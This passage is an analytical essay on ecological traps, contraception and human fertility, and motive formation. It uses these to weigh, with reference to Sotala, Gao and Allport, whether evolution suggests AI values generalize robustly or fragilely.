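A more attractive cue is not always a clear superstimulus. In one of Robertson and Hutto's hypothetical cases, a bird judges habitat by shrub density, and a restoration programme plants shrubs at normal density on poor land. Robertson and Hutto count this as a change in the cue, because the cue at that site has become stronger. But the bird meets a familiar cue at a familiar strength, with a worse outcome than before. This is closer to decoupling than to a superstimulus, because the bird would respond to the shrubs even if exaggerating a cue had no effect on birds.

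### A choice between two sites

Suppose a bird always picks the site with the stronger cue, and that a site's cue used to match its value, so a site with a cue of 6 was worth 6. Two changes can then mislead the bird.

| Change | Site the bird picks | Site it passes over |
|---|---|---|
| A more attractive site appears | New site: cue 9, value 3 | Old site: cue 6, value 6 |
| The old site loses its value | Old site: cue 6, value 1 | Alternative: cue 5, value 5 |

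The bird chooses wrongly both times, giving up 3 units of value when the new site appears and 4 when the old site declines. Its behaviour is new only in the first case. In the second, it does exactly what its ancestors did, so someone who watched only its behaviour would notice nothing wrong.

A more cautious rule would help with only one of these changes. If the bird ignored any cue above 8, it would pass over the new site and keep its 6. The same limit wouldn't help with the declining site, because a cue of 6 is in the range where following the cue had always worked. A superstimulus makes the response go wrong outside the conditions that shaped it, as in the account of peak shift and giant eggs, while decoupling makes it go wrong in the middle of its usual range.

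The remedies differ too. Lowering the new site's cue below 6 sends the bird back to a site worth 6, so it recovers its whole loss. If the declining site's cue is lowered below 5, the bird moves to the alternative, which is worth only 5. Raising the alternative's cue above 6 has the same effect. Only restoring the old site gets the bird back to 6.

Robertson and Blumstein divide practical measures in much the same way, into those that make the bad option less attractive and those that improve survival or reproduction. Solar panels polarize light and attract egg-laying insects, much as asphalt does. Horváth and colleagues found in 2010 that a grid of non-polarizing white lines almost entirely removed the attraction for three families of insects. Robertson and Blumstein report that the maker of the Australian beer bottles removed the bumps from the glass, after which the jewel beetles lost interest.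 They add that males had ignored fertile females nearby, which the original trial did not test. Conservationists can't make a cold stretch of ocean less attractive to penguins, so they have to bring back the fish.

### How often each mechanism occurs

In two of the five studies that met Robertson and Hutto's requirements, one on mayflies and one on dragonflies drawn to oil slicks, only the cue had changed. In the longspur study, only the value had changed, as far as anyone could tell. In the bunting study, both had changed. The fifth study was on blackcaps, songbirds that settled first in plantations of an introduced tree and lost more nests there. In that case, either the cue alone or both the cue and the value could have changed.

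Five studies are too few to estimate a frequency. Robertson, Rehage and Sih reviewed the field again in 2013 and found that most severe traps involved changes in both cues and values. In their systematic review, *Ecological traps* (2016), Hale and Swearer observed that researchers had mostly compared small numbers of habitat patches close together. The evidence has grown since 2006. Robertson and Blumstein searched 594 papers and counted 43 that clearly demonstrated a trap, together affecting 100 species.

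Among known severe traps, cases where only the outcome changed therefore seem less common than cases where both the cue and the outcome changed. But the published record may undercount the first kind. Mayflies swarming over a road are easy to notice, but when animals keep to their old habits, researchers have to measure survival or breeding to find out that anything is wrong.

### Why lost value can be more dangerous

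Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012), in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, asked whether the way a trap forms affects a population's chance of surviving it. They simulated migratory birds in a landscape with room for about 1,000 individuals. A habitat's yearly growth factor is roughly the adult survival rate plus the number of young per adult times the survival rate of the young. For the best habitat this is 0.6 + 1.57 × 0.3, or about 1.07, so a population there grows by about 7% a year. The factor is about 1.02 in moderate habitat and 0.83 in trap habitat.

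For the first 20 simulated years, the birds preferred the best habitat and did well. Then one of two changes occurred. In a degradation trap, best habitat turned into trap habitat, but the birds preferred it as much as before. In a novel habitat trap, the best habitat stayed intact, but an equal area of formerly useless land turned into trap habitat that resembled it.

Fletcher and colleagues tracked the consequences with the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes the average of a trait:

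w̄Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢΔzᵢ)

Let zᵢ be 1 if bird i settles in the preferred habitat and 0 if it settles in the moderate one. Its fitness wᵢ is the number of birds it contributes to the following year, counting itself if it survives. The left-hand side is average fitness times the yearly change in the average of z. The covariance on the right measures selection, and is positive if birds in the preferred habitat have higher fitness than the others and negative if they have lower fitness. The last term measures how far the next generation's choices depart from those of its parents.

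Suppose that 80% of the birds settle in the preferred habitat. The covariance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, times the difference between the two growth factors. Before the change, it is 0.16 × (1.07 − 1.02), or 0.008, so selection mildly favours the preference. After complete degradation, it is 0.16 × (0.83 − 1.02), or about −0.030, so selection against the preference is almost four times as strong as selection for it was before.

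Meanwhile, the population shrinks by about 13% a year, because its average growth factor is 0.8 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 1.02, or about 0.87. In a novel habitat trap of the same size, the birds that follow the cue might divide evenly between the real habitat and the copy. The growth factor would then be 0.4 × 1.07 + 0.4 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 1.02, or about 0.96. If these rates held for ten years, 1,000 birds would fall to about 240 under degradation and about 690 with the novel habitat.

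The full simulations, 37,500 for each kind of trap, followed the birds for a century after the change. Degradation traps led to extinction more often because, as in the example, a copy leaves some of the real habitat in place, so some birds that follow the old cue still end up in good habitat.

Degradation makes the whole landscape poorer, which could by itself explain the extra extinctions. Fletcher and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which they adjusted the quality of the degraded habitat until both landscapes had the same overall growth factor. Degradation was still more dangerous, but by much less. The statistic measuring the influence of trap type fell from 2,883 to 195, while the one for the strength of the birds' initial preference rose from 3,670 to 4,846. Much of the original difference therefore seems to come from the loss of good habitat itself. The model also does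 not test a superstimulus, because the new habitat only resembled the old. An exaggerated cue would draw more birds away from the good habitat and could narrow the gap further.

A trap can also get worse as the population shrinks. When there are many birds, late arrivals find the preferred territories taken and have to settle in the less attractive habitat, which is now the better one. When few birds remain, each can have the territory it prefers, so a larger share of them settle in the trap.

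Some simulated populations escaped the trap by evolving a different preference. Whether they did depended heavily on how accurately the young inherited their parents' preferences. Moderate errors in inheritance helped because they produced some birds with unusual preferences, which selection could then favour. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015) modelled groups of linked populations in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* and found that traps did the most harm when they were highly attractive, greatly reduced fitness and made up a large share of the habitat.

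Most of what biologists know about extinction caused by traps comes from models of this sort, because field studies have usually measured only short-term harm. But Robertson and Blumstein cite a population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly that a trap is known to have wiped out.

### Learning to leave a trap

Greggor and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, argue that it is harder for an animal to learn to stop following a cue that no longer benefits it than biologists tend to expect. The animal has to perceive the cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and then adjust its behaviour, and a trap can interfere at any of these steps.

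Some traps give an animal only one chance, because the mistake kills it or it makes the choice only once in its life. In others, the animal doesn't see the outcome. Many frogs leave a pond after laying their eggs, so if a warmer climate dries the pond early and the tadpoles die, the mother never finds out. Even an animal that experiences the failures may not respond to them. If an option has always brought rewards irregularly but done well on average, a run of failures looks like ordinary bad luck. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement effect, and it is a particular obstacle after decoupling because the animal has a long history of success with the same cue.

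Species from honey bees to primates can learn that a formerly good option has turned bad, which is called reversal learning. It comes more easily to animals that can suppress a habit and occasionally try alternatives. Some animals also apply a lesson from a mild case to a dangerous one. Northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, can survive eating a small poisonous cane toad, and those that do may then avoid the large toads that would kill them.

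Learning can also create a trap. Cape gannets learned to follow fishing boats and eat the unwanted fish thrown overboard. The fish were an easy meal at first, but the gannets came to rely on them, and they are unsuitable for chicks. To escape, the gannets would have to learn to avoid something that rewards them every time. General intelligence doesn't guarantee an escape, and Greggor and colleagues give the human attraction to sugar and fat as an example.

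Later work has mostly refined the predictions about which animals will fall into traps. In *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory*, Pollack, Munson and colleagues (2022) use signal detection theory to compare the consequences of responding wrongly with those of failing to respond, and so predict which animals will make mistakes and how serious those mistakes will be. Well-documented escapes from traps remain rare. According to Robertson and Blumstein, it is unclear how much learning and evolution each contribute to them.

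*Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* (2025), a field study of coral reef fish, reports that juveniles settled on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their own species were there. It describes this as a potential trap. If those juveniles survive and stay, they may become the cue that attracts the next generation, so the mistake could continue after they die.

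### What the trapped animals do not know

In nearly all of these cases, something outside the animal, such as a road, a fishing fleet or a flood, changed the cue or its outcome, and the animal went on as before. This makes error a likely explanation, and error rules out inner misalignment. A penguin in empty water is presumably looking for fish. If it knew where the fish had gone, it would have every reason to follow them. The cue no longer leads the penguin to what it wants, which harms both the penguin and its genetic fitness.

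The gannets come closer to a mismatch of goals, because they get the meal they seek, but it no longer benefits their fitness as it once did, and their chicks suffer. However, the gannets learned this habit from recent rewards, so fresh training explains at least part of it, and nothing suggests that they connect the discarded fish with the condition of their young. It is also hard to establish what a trapped animal is seeking, as with the jewel beetles. Robertson and Chalfoun (2016), in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation*, describe the sensory and cognitive mechanisms behind traps as still poorly understood.

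A couple who use contraception intend to prevent pregnancy, whereas none of these animals breaks the link between cue and outcome on purpose. A mayfly that chooses asphalt, for example, is not trying to avoid having offspring.

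## What does contraception show about what people want?

Contraception is probably the most common example in the argument from evolution. In the usual account, natural selection gave people a desire for sex because sex led to children, and contraception now lets people satisfy that desire without having children. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, a review of evolutionary explanations for small families, lists this account as the "adaptive lag" hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, selection never shaped people to choose the best family size, because the desire for sex was enough to produce children.

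Contraception separates sex from conception, but this doesn't explain why people use it. If people wanted only sex, and technology happened to prevent children, they would be roughly like the penguins that still swim to cold water after the fish have gone. But a couple may use contraception because they want two children rather than seven. In that case, they have a small family because they want one, and contraception is the means.

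### Status, sex and potential conceptions

Some of the best-known evidence for the usual account comes from research on men's social status. In many earlier societies, rich and powerful men had more wives and children than other men. In modern industrial societies this link seemed to have vanished, and in 1986 Daniel Vining called its absence "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology". *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (Pérusse, 1993) proposed that high status still brings men more sex, but that contraception and monogamy stop this from producing more children.

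Pérusse surveyed French speakers in Quebec. He compared men's status with the number of children they had, and also with an estimate of how many conceptions they would have caused without contraception. Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, gives the formula for this estimate:

N = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − p)^Pᵢ]

The sum runs over all the female partners a man had in a given period. Pᵢ is the number of times he had sex with partner i, and p is the chance of conception from a single act. The expression in brackets is the chance that partner i conceives. If p is 0.03, a man who has sex 100 times with one partner scores 0.95 potential conceptions, while a man who has sex ten times with each of ten partners scores 2.63. Extra partners raise the score more than extra acts because a woman who is already pregnant cannot conceive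 again.

After adjusting for age, Pérusse found no correlation between a man's status and his number of children (0.00). The correlation between status and potential conceptions was 0.16, and among unmarried men in their thirties it was 0.63. He concluded that high status would still bring men more children if contraception and monogamy did not prevent it.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds. Pérusse describes the sample as representative in the abstract, but according to Kanazawa it consisted of 433 acquaintances of students at two universities, recruited through one another, and some subgroups had as few as eight members. Pérusse also writes there that status accounts for "as much as 62%" of the variation in potential fertility. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation and one of 0.63 for about 40%, so the 62% figure presumably comes from an even narrower comparison.

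Kanazawa repeated the test with the General Social Survey, which interviews a representative sample of American adults. He adjusted for age, race, marital status and religion, and found that among 3,181 men, those with higher incomes reported more sexual partners and more frequent sex. In a larger sample from the same survey, men with higher incomes had very slightly fewer children. These results support Pérusse's with much better data, but the effects are small. An unmarried man whose income was one standard deviation above average reported only about 0.09 standard deviations more partners in the previous five years.

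The link between men's status and children may never have vanished. Fieder and Huber, in *The effects of sex and childlessness*, used official records on 7,000 men and 7,000 women in Sweden born between 1945 and 1955, nearly all of whom had finished having children. Men with higher incomes had more children, mainly because fewer of them were childless. About 33% of men in the lowest income group had no children, compared with 13% in the highest. Among fathers, income made no significant difference to how many children they had. Women with higher incomes had somewhat fewer children.

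Pérusse's estimate also assumes that people would have had the same sex lives without contraception. Many would surely have been more cautious if every encounter had carried a risk of pregnancy, so the estimate probably overstates how many children high-status men would have had.

Even an exact estimate would not show what men want. A man who cares only about sex would use contraception to avoid the trouble of children, and a man who wants sex and exactly two children would use it for most of his life. Both would have far more potential conceptions than children, so to tell them apart, researchers have to look at whether people also want children.

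### The desire for children

Kaj Sotala argues in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* that people want children as well as sex. A desire for sex was never enough to leave descendants, because children die unless someone looks after them for years. Sotala infers that selection also favoured a desire to have children and to care for them, including other people's. People have these desires for their own sake, and contraception doesn't remove them.

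Sotala also denies that people only recently became able to limit their families. He quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of how different societies treat children, on infanticide among South American foragers. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, where women commonly had several brief affairs before settling with a partner, two anthropologists recorded 141 births, of which 54 (38%) ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Parents can also cause an infant's death by neglect, without taking any action.

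The same book reports that people have more children where children are useful. Farmers can put children to work early, and they often have large families. Foragers must feed their children well into their teens and carry the youngest from camp to camp. Mothers also need relatives to help with the children. Sotala concludes that selection gave people several desires and a way of weighing them according to circumstances. He also cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that growing wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers. If so, people in rich countries have small families because their evolved psychology is working as it always has.

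Infanticide among foragers shows that parents limited their families before modern contraception, and that sex did not always lead to a child being raised. But it is poor evidence that these parents had fewer descendants as a result. A mother who already carries one small child through the forest may lose both if she tries to carry two, so infanticide may leave her with more surviving children over her lifetime. A couple in a rich city who stop at one child do not usually face that danger, so limiting a family can raise fitness in the first case and lower it in the second.

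A commenter on Sotala's essay objects that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because the mother still goes through a dangerous pregnancy that takes a lot of energy. The commenter argues that contraception would have changed little if the two were equivalent, but it has had large effects everywhere. Sotala replies that he did not mean they were equivalent.

The AI researcher Leo Gao accepts most of Sotala's facts, including that people have several desires that lead to children, but replies that the argument from evolution doesn't require people to have lost any of them. These desires reliably produced surviving children in the old environment and now produce fewer and fewer. Gao bets that even foragers had enough children to replace themselves. He offers no data, but a group that fell short for many generations would have died out unless outsiders joined it.

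Gao's reply holds even if Sotala is right about human motives. Suppose people have always weighed children against comfort, status and freedom. Where food was scarce and contraception crude, they still had enough children to continue their line, but in a modern city they may not. People would then be weighing their desires as they always had but leaving fewer descendants, as in the ecologists' cases of decoupling.

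Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22% of those polled neither had children nor wanted them, and he takes the other 78% as a sign that the desire for children remains strong. That group may include people who had children by accident and people who were undecided, so at most 78% of those polled had ever wanted children.

The effort some people make to have children is better evidence. The blogger dynomight points out in *Indirect lessons from human alignment* that birth control could have stopped people from having babies, but it didn't. People freeze their eggs and sperm, go through difficult fertility treatments and adopt at great expense, which they would not do if they wanted only sex.

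### Smaller families before the pill

Fertility in France began to fall in the late eighteenth century, well over a hundred years before the pill, so the arrival of effective contraceptives did not start the decline. Historians generally credit withdrawal and abstinence, which people had long known about. The French case shows that couples could decide to have smaller families and act on the decision without a new invention. It does not show that separating sex from conception was unimportant, because withdrawal does that too, although less reliably than a condom.

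The economist Lant Pritchett made a similar case for poorer countries in the late twentieth century. In *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (Pritchett, 1994), he used household surveys to ask whether women in high-fertility countries had more children because they lacked contraceptives or because they wanted larger families. He compared three measures of desired fertility with actual fertility, which ranged in his sample from 8.5 births per woman in Yemen in 1979 to 2.2 in Thailand in 1987.

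| Measure of desired fertility | Share of the variation in actual fertility it accounts for | Extra births per extra desired child |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal number of children, averaged over women's answers | 65% | 0.79 |
| Actual fertility minus births beyond the desired family size | 92% | 0.93 |
| Births counted as wanted, judging by women's plans for more | 89% | 0.95 |

In countries where women wanted one more child on average, they had nearly one more. Unwanted births occurred everywhere, but they were no more common in high-fertility countries than in others. Pritchett concluded that family planning programmes explain at most 5% of the differences in fertility between countries. He argued that contraceptives cost little compared with a child, so their price should rarely decide whether a couple has another child.

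Women may be reluctant to describe a child they already have as unwanted, which would make desired fertility look closer to actual fertility than it is. To avoid this bias, Pritchett used women's answers about whether they wanted more children. A mother of four can say she wants no more without describing any of her children as unwanted. He kept only the part of the differences in desired fertility that these answers could predict, and the results hardly changed.

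However, some of the agreement comes from how researchers calculate the measures. The two that fit best start with actual births and subtract the unwanted ones, so a country with many births tends to score high on both. The ideal number of children isn't calculated from births, and it accounts for only 65% of the variation. Pritchett attributes the lower figure to measurement error, which may be right, but the lower figure also leaves more room for other causes.

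A high correlation also cannot show which variable influences the other. Robey, Rutstein and Morris, whom Pritchett criticizes, observed that differences in contraceptive use also explain about 90% of the variation in fertility. Both figures can be correct, because people who want fewer children use more contraception.

Other researchers disputed Pritchett's conclusion from the start. Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agreed that social and economic changes are very important causes of falling fertility but rejected his claim that family planning programmes have only a small effect. Bongaarts (2024), in *Fertility transitions in the Global South*, argued that Pritchett had drawn conclusions about change over time from a comparison of countries. In studies that follow countries over time, a decline in wanted births accounts for between 53% and 74% of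 the fall in fertility, and a decline in unwanted births accounts for the rest.

Bongaarts also criticizes the opposite view. Ibitoye, Casterline and Zhang calculated in 2022 that changes in people's preferences account for less than 10% of the rise in modern contraceptive use, or about 15% by a more elaborate method. They relied on a question about whether women wanted more children, and the answer depends on when the women married. Of two 30-year-olds who each want three children, the one who married at 18 probably has all three and wants no more, while the one who married at 28 still wants more. If women in a country begin to marry later, their demand for children can therefore seem unchanged even while the number they want is falling. Ibitoye and colleagues also treated contraceptive use as independent of the wish for a small family, although a woman who has all the children she wants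 at 25 has a strong reason to find a method that works.

Bongaarts concludes that both smaller desired families and better means of achieving them drive the decline. He acknowledges that the range of 53% to 74% may be slightly too high, because the studies behind it assume that people's preferences fully determine how well they act on those preferences.

The demographers disagree about how much of the decline comes from new wishes and how much from old ones, but on either view people use contraception because they want to limit their families. An unwanted birth is one that the woman would have avoided if she could, so contraception that prevents it lets her act on a wish she already had. Neither side supports the idea that people want only sex and that technology happens to stop the children.

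Part of the decline in births may not reduce the number of surviving children. Bongaarts lists falling child mortality, together with women's education, as essential for the shift to smaller families. To raise three children, a couple needs five births on average if 40% of children die young, but only about three if almost none do. Lower child mortality cannot explain, however, why women in many countries now have fewer than two children on average. The United Nations' 2024 estimates put the world average at about 2.3 births per woman, with more than half of countries below the roughly 2.1 needed to replace the population in the long run. South Korea had about 0.75 births per woman in 2024.

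### Fewer children, more grandchildren?

Low fertility would not be a departure from fitness if people with small families eventually had more descendants. Biologists take this possibility seriously because having as many babies as possible is rarely the best way to spread one's genes. Mace writes in *When not to have another baby* that a "Darwinian demon" that reproduced at the maximum rate would fail in the real world. Parents have limited food, time and money, and each additional child leaves less for the others.

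There is evidence of this trade-off in populations without modern contraception. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* uses church registers to follow families in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland over three generations, and reports a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well they did. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a 2025 review, gives the example of !Kung mothers in the Kalahari, who carry their children for longer where there are more predators and so wait longer before the next pregnancy.

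If a couple has four children and each of them has two, the couple will have eight grandchildren. A couple with two children would match that only if each child had four. An advantage in education or wealth could in principle make up the difference, but only if it eventually led to larger families. Jason Collins makes this point about the theory in general in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*, arguing that investing in fewer children can raise fitness only if it eventually produces additional descendants.

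Goodman, Koupil and Lawson looked for that payoff in a 2012 study of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. According to the Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012), people with fewer children had fewer descendants in total, though those descendants were more successful socially and economically for up to four generations. The extra wealth did not lead to enough extra children to make up for the small family at the start.

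The study covers one cohort in one country, and Sweden's welfare state may have protected the children of large families from disadvantages that would have harmed them elsewhere. Four generations is also a short time in evolutionary terms, and family wealth might be decisive in a famine or war that none of these people lived through. Still, the study followed descendants long enough to test the theory fairly, and the result counted against it.

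The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where some of the researchers worked, describes limiting family size as a strategic choice to improve the success of children and grandchildren. If that is why parents do it, the Swedish result is a case of decoupling that has nothing to do with the desire for sex. Parents want their children to do well. In earlier societies, people who did well usually had more surviving children, so a parent who helped a child to rise also gained grandchildren. Vogl, an economist, reports that more skilled parents had more children than others until fertility began to decline, and fewer afterwards. A parent who now spends heavily on one child's education is successfully pursuing an old aim, but it no longer brings as many descendants as it once did.

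*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists a related hypothesis, "embodied capital maximisation". More hunting lessons eventually stop helping a forager, but modern labour markets reward skill, and there is almost no limit to how much parents can spend on educating a child. Each child then becomes more expensive, so parents have fewer. The review classes low fertility as maladaptive under both this hypothesis and adaptive lag. Under adaptive lag, parents never evolved to choose a family size, whereas under embodied capital they choose a small one for the sake of the children they have.

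### Selection for larger families

If people with small families leave fewer descendants, and children tend to resemble their parents in family size, large families should become more common. The economist Theodore Bergstrom, whom Vogl quotes, raised the "disquieting possibility" that low Western birth rates will not last.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled this as a cultural process. In a simple version, fertility fell and then returned to its original level as the descendants of people with large families took over the population. In a second version, where some people had different preferences from their parents, fertility only partly recovered. They concluded that fertility would stay low only if new lifestyles with few children kept appearing. The Royal Society's *A fertile future?* notes that the models leave out limited resources,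 governments and the mass media, and treat lifestyles as a set of separate options.

Whether a group with large families comes to dominate a population depends on how many of its children also have large families. Suppose women in such a group have three children each, about 1.5 of them daughters. If 80% of the daughters also have large families, each woman has an average of 1.2 daughters who carry on the pattern, and the group grows by a fifth every generation. If only 60% do, the average is 0.9 and the group shrinks, even though every woman has more than the two children needed to replace herself and her partner.

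The actual resemblance between parents and children in family size is modest. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites old data on the British upper classes in which the correlation between a mother's and a daughter's number of children ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. Even the higher figure accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Kolk and colleagues describe the association as substantial and growing, but in France it has weakened. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that, after adjusting for social and economic differences, the link was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born about 35 years earlier.

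Genes could have the same effect as upbringing. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* simulated a population with inherited differences in fertility after an environmental change reduced family size. People who kept having children passed on whatever inclined them to do so, and average fertility rose again. The paper suggested that a then-recent rise in birth rates in rich countries was the start of a lasting recovery. That rise did not continue, but this counts against the paper's timing more than its mechanism, because selection takes generations and social changes can lower fertility much faster than selection raises it. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that inherited differences in fertility still make a stable world population unlikely in the foreseeable future.

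If the models are right, natural selection in modern conditions already favours people who want larger families. That supports the claim that small families reduce fitness, but it doesn't show that people will come to care about fitness itself. Selection could instead strengthen the desire for children or a dislike of contraception. Either would be another proxy for fitness, which some later technology might let people satisfy without increasing their fitness.

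### Donors and adopters

Sperm donation and adoption help to show what people want when they want children. A sperm donor can have many genetic children without raising any of them, and adoptive parents raise children who usually carry none of their genes. If people wanted genetic descendants, men would be eager to donate and adoption would have little appeal.

Dynomight mentions a Dutch sperm donor who may have 1,000 biological children, far more than any ordinary family has, and donors do not pay to raise the children. The commenter who criticized Sotala on infanticide challenges the reader with the same point. A man with an ordinary number of children could increase his fitness more than a hundredfold by donating often, with less effort than many people put into video games, yet he doesn't donate even after someone explains this to him.

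The comparison applies mostly to men, because donating eggs requires medical treatment and a woman can donate far fewer eggs than a man can sperm. But for men, it rules out the explanations that make low fertility hard to interpret. A couple who stop at two children may be unable to afford a third, or may believe that two well-educated children will leave more descendants than four poor ones. Neither reason applies to a man who could donate sperm and have dozens of children raised at other people's expense.

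Sotala answers that sperm banks did not exist in the environment where people evolved, so selection never favoured using them. That explains why few men want to donate, but it also implies that people do not generally want whatever would increase their fitness, and instead want something more specific that used to correlate with it. Dynomight considers the reply that sperm banks are an edge case, and that birth rates are falling mainly because people do not care enough about being parents. That may be why birth rates are falling, but a preference that shows up only in unusual conditions is still informative, just as a maze with blue doors reveals what an agent was following when all the doors were red.

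Adoption, like contraception, is evidence that people want things other than passing on their genes. Adoptive parents can give an unrelated child the same care they would give a biological one, knowing that the child does not carry their genes. Many adopt only after failing to conceive, so genetic parenthood clearly matters to some of them, but if it were all that mattered, they would have no reason to adopt. Adoption satisfies their desire to bring up a child, which for most of human history would nearly always have meant bringing up a relative.

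## Do people pursue ends that have no counterpart in their evolutionary past?

People who adopt a child or use contraception still want familiar things, such as a family, sex or a comfortable life. Mathematicians, monks and people who send money to strangers on another continent seem to want things that no forager wanted, such as a proof of a theorem about prime numbers. These pursuits are the most likely examples of new goals, but some of them may be old desires in an unfamiliar form.

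### New objects, new actions and new ends

People can take up new activities to satisfy old drives. Computer games are new, but Sotala thinks people play them for reasons that the first hunter-gatherers shared, such as passing the time, enjoying a story, being with others and feeling competent. The philosopher Kim Sterelny gives a less obvious example in *From fitness to utility*. Meriam men in the Torres Strait hunt turtles with shop-bought equipment, and the custom may be quite recent. The anthropologists who studied it argue that the hunters gain status and esteem rather than calories.

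Other pursuits involve new actions. For most of history nobody could have tried to rid the world of a disease. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people manufactured vaccines, set up international bodies and eradicated smallpox. Gao believes they were moved by curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, all of which are old. He points out that an outside observer might instead think humans had suddenly acquired a drive to eradicate diseases.

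An end is new in the strongest sense only if people value it for its own sake and it serves no older drive. Whether an end meets these conditions depends on a person's motives, not on its effect on fitness.

Asking people why they pursue a goal can help show whether it is an end or a means. A health worker will say that smallpox kills people, so eradicating it is a means. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true may give no further reason, which suggests that knowing is an end for her. But people don't always know what motivates them, and she might lose interest if nobody ever read her proofs.

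### What Sotala and Gao disagree about

Sotala extends his account of family size to everything people do. In his view, people weigh many evolved desires, including a desire to make art, and culture changes only the weights. He accepts a weak version of the argument from evolution, that creatures in new conditions may depart to some unknown extent from what selection favoured. He rejects a strong version, that human behaviour is now completely at odds with what it used to be. He thinks the strong version would be true only if something like the drive to make art had appeared from nowhere, and he doubts that anyone believes that.

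Gao doesn't believe it either, but replies that the argument never depended on it. He argues that drives differ in how closely they specify behaviour. With breathing or blinking, the goal and the behaviour are practically the same, but people have to work out almost entirely for themselves how to satisfy a desire for knowledge or justice. Selection could favour curiosity only through what foragers were able to do, such as trying plants to see which were edible. The same curiosity now leads people to launch rockets and do abstract mathematics. An abstract drive can therefore stay the same while the actions it produces change drastically, as soon as some important fact about the world changes.

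Sotala agrees about the actions but doubts that they amount to a change of values. He imagines telling people in the distant past about a group who invented a powerful magic and used it to destroy a disease. The listeners might wonder why the group cured all of humanity and not just its own tribe, but they would understand the wish to end the disease, and anyone who had lost a relative to it might call the group heroes. A race to the moon would make sense to them too, since people settled the Pacific islands by long sea voyages.

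A tribal warrior who admires killing and enslaving the neighbours would be disgusted by office work and universal human rights. Sotala explains this difference by arguing that deep values, such as love, respect and power, stay fairly constant, while people learn strategies for obtaining them. These strategies shape what people find beautiful or disgusting. If the warrior discovered other ways to earn respect, he might come to find modern society less horrible.

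Sotala and Gao agree on most of the psychology but apply different standards. Sotala asks whether an ancestor could understand the motive, while Gao asks how far the action departs from anything people did before. Gao's example, the smallpox campaign, fits both accounts because its motive is easy to understand and it had no precedent. Sotala adds that people would generally be happy with an AI that carried its drives into new situations in this way. That seems too optimistic, since people can understand a conqueror's motives and still object to the conquest. The smallpox campaign also doesn't show a departure from fitness, because smallpox killed many children and eradicating it probably helped people to leave descendants.

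Both also treat the basic drives as more or less fixed. Sotala's warrior can give up his taste for battle because it is only a strategy for winning respect. But if a learned taste can survive after it stops serving any deeper value, it has become an end of its own.

### How a means becomes an end

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought people pursued new ends all the time. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) described adult motives as "self-sustaining, contemporary systems" that grow out of earlier motives but no longer depend on them. He called this independence functional autonomy, and compared such a motive to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer gets its food from it. In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. In another, a miser who learned thrift in poverty keeps hoarding when he is rich.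 Similarly, a good workman cannot do a slipshod job, even when his standards cost him money.

Some of his evidence came from experiments. Rats that would learn a habit only when hungry often kept performing it after they had eaten their fill. Rats that had learned a long route to a goal kept using it for a while after learning a shorter one. In another experiment, a researcher put collodion, a sticky liquid, on rats' ears to make them clean themselves. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still making many more cleaning movements than usual.

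These experiments show that behaviour can outlast its original reason, but a rat that takes the long way round is probably following a habit rather than pursuing a goal. The human examples are better evidence of goals, because a banker who misses the sea can plan a voyage. But they are anecdotes, and old motives could explain several of them. The banker may miss his youth or his shipmates. Allport also describes a mother who at first looks after an unwanted child because she fears the law or the neighbours, and comes to love the child by caring for it. Her love could easily come from an old parental drive that became active late.

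William McDougall, a psychologist who traced all motives to a small set of instincts, objected that if practice could turn a skill into a motive, people should feel an ever stronger urge to walk or get dressed, since they have practised both for years. Allport replied that a skill provides its own motive only while it is imperfect. A toddler who is learning to walk does so for the sake of walking, but no longer has that motive once walking is automatic. Nobody ever finishes with art, science, religion or love, so these can occupy a person for life. He also cited experiments in which people went back to interrupted tasks, even against considerable opposition.

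This answers McDougall but makes the motives look less new. If work attracts people because it is unfinished, then a mathematician and a stamp collector may share a single, possibly very old, drive to complete things. Allport could reply that the mathematician wants to finish her proof and would not be content with a jigsaw puzzle. That difference is real, but whether it makes her goal new depends on how narrowly we describe the goal.

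### Values that spread without descendants

Allport's account concerns individuals, but culture can pass a value on to millions. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural change with models adapted from population genetics, argue that a value can spread even if the people who hold it have few children, because childless people can still be teachers, employers or celebrities. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a trade-off between becoming a "cultural parent" and becoming a biological one. Most people can have children, but few can hold influential positions such as chief executive. People who compete for these positions may have fewer children as a result, and those who succeed are visible to many others who might copy them.

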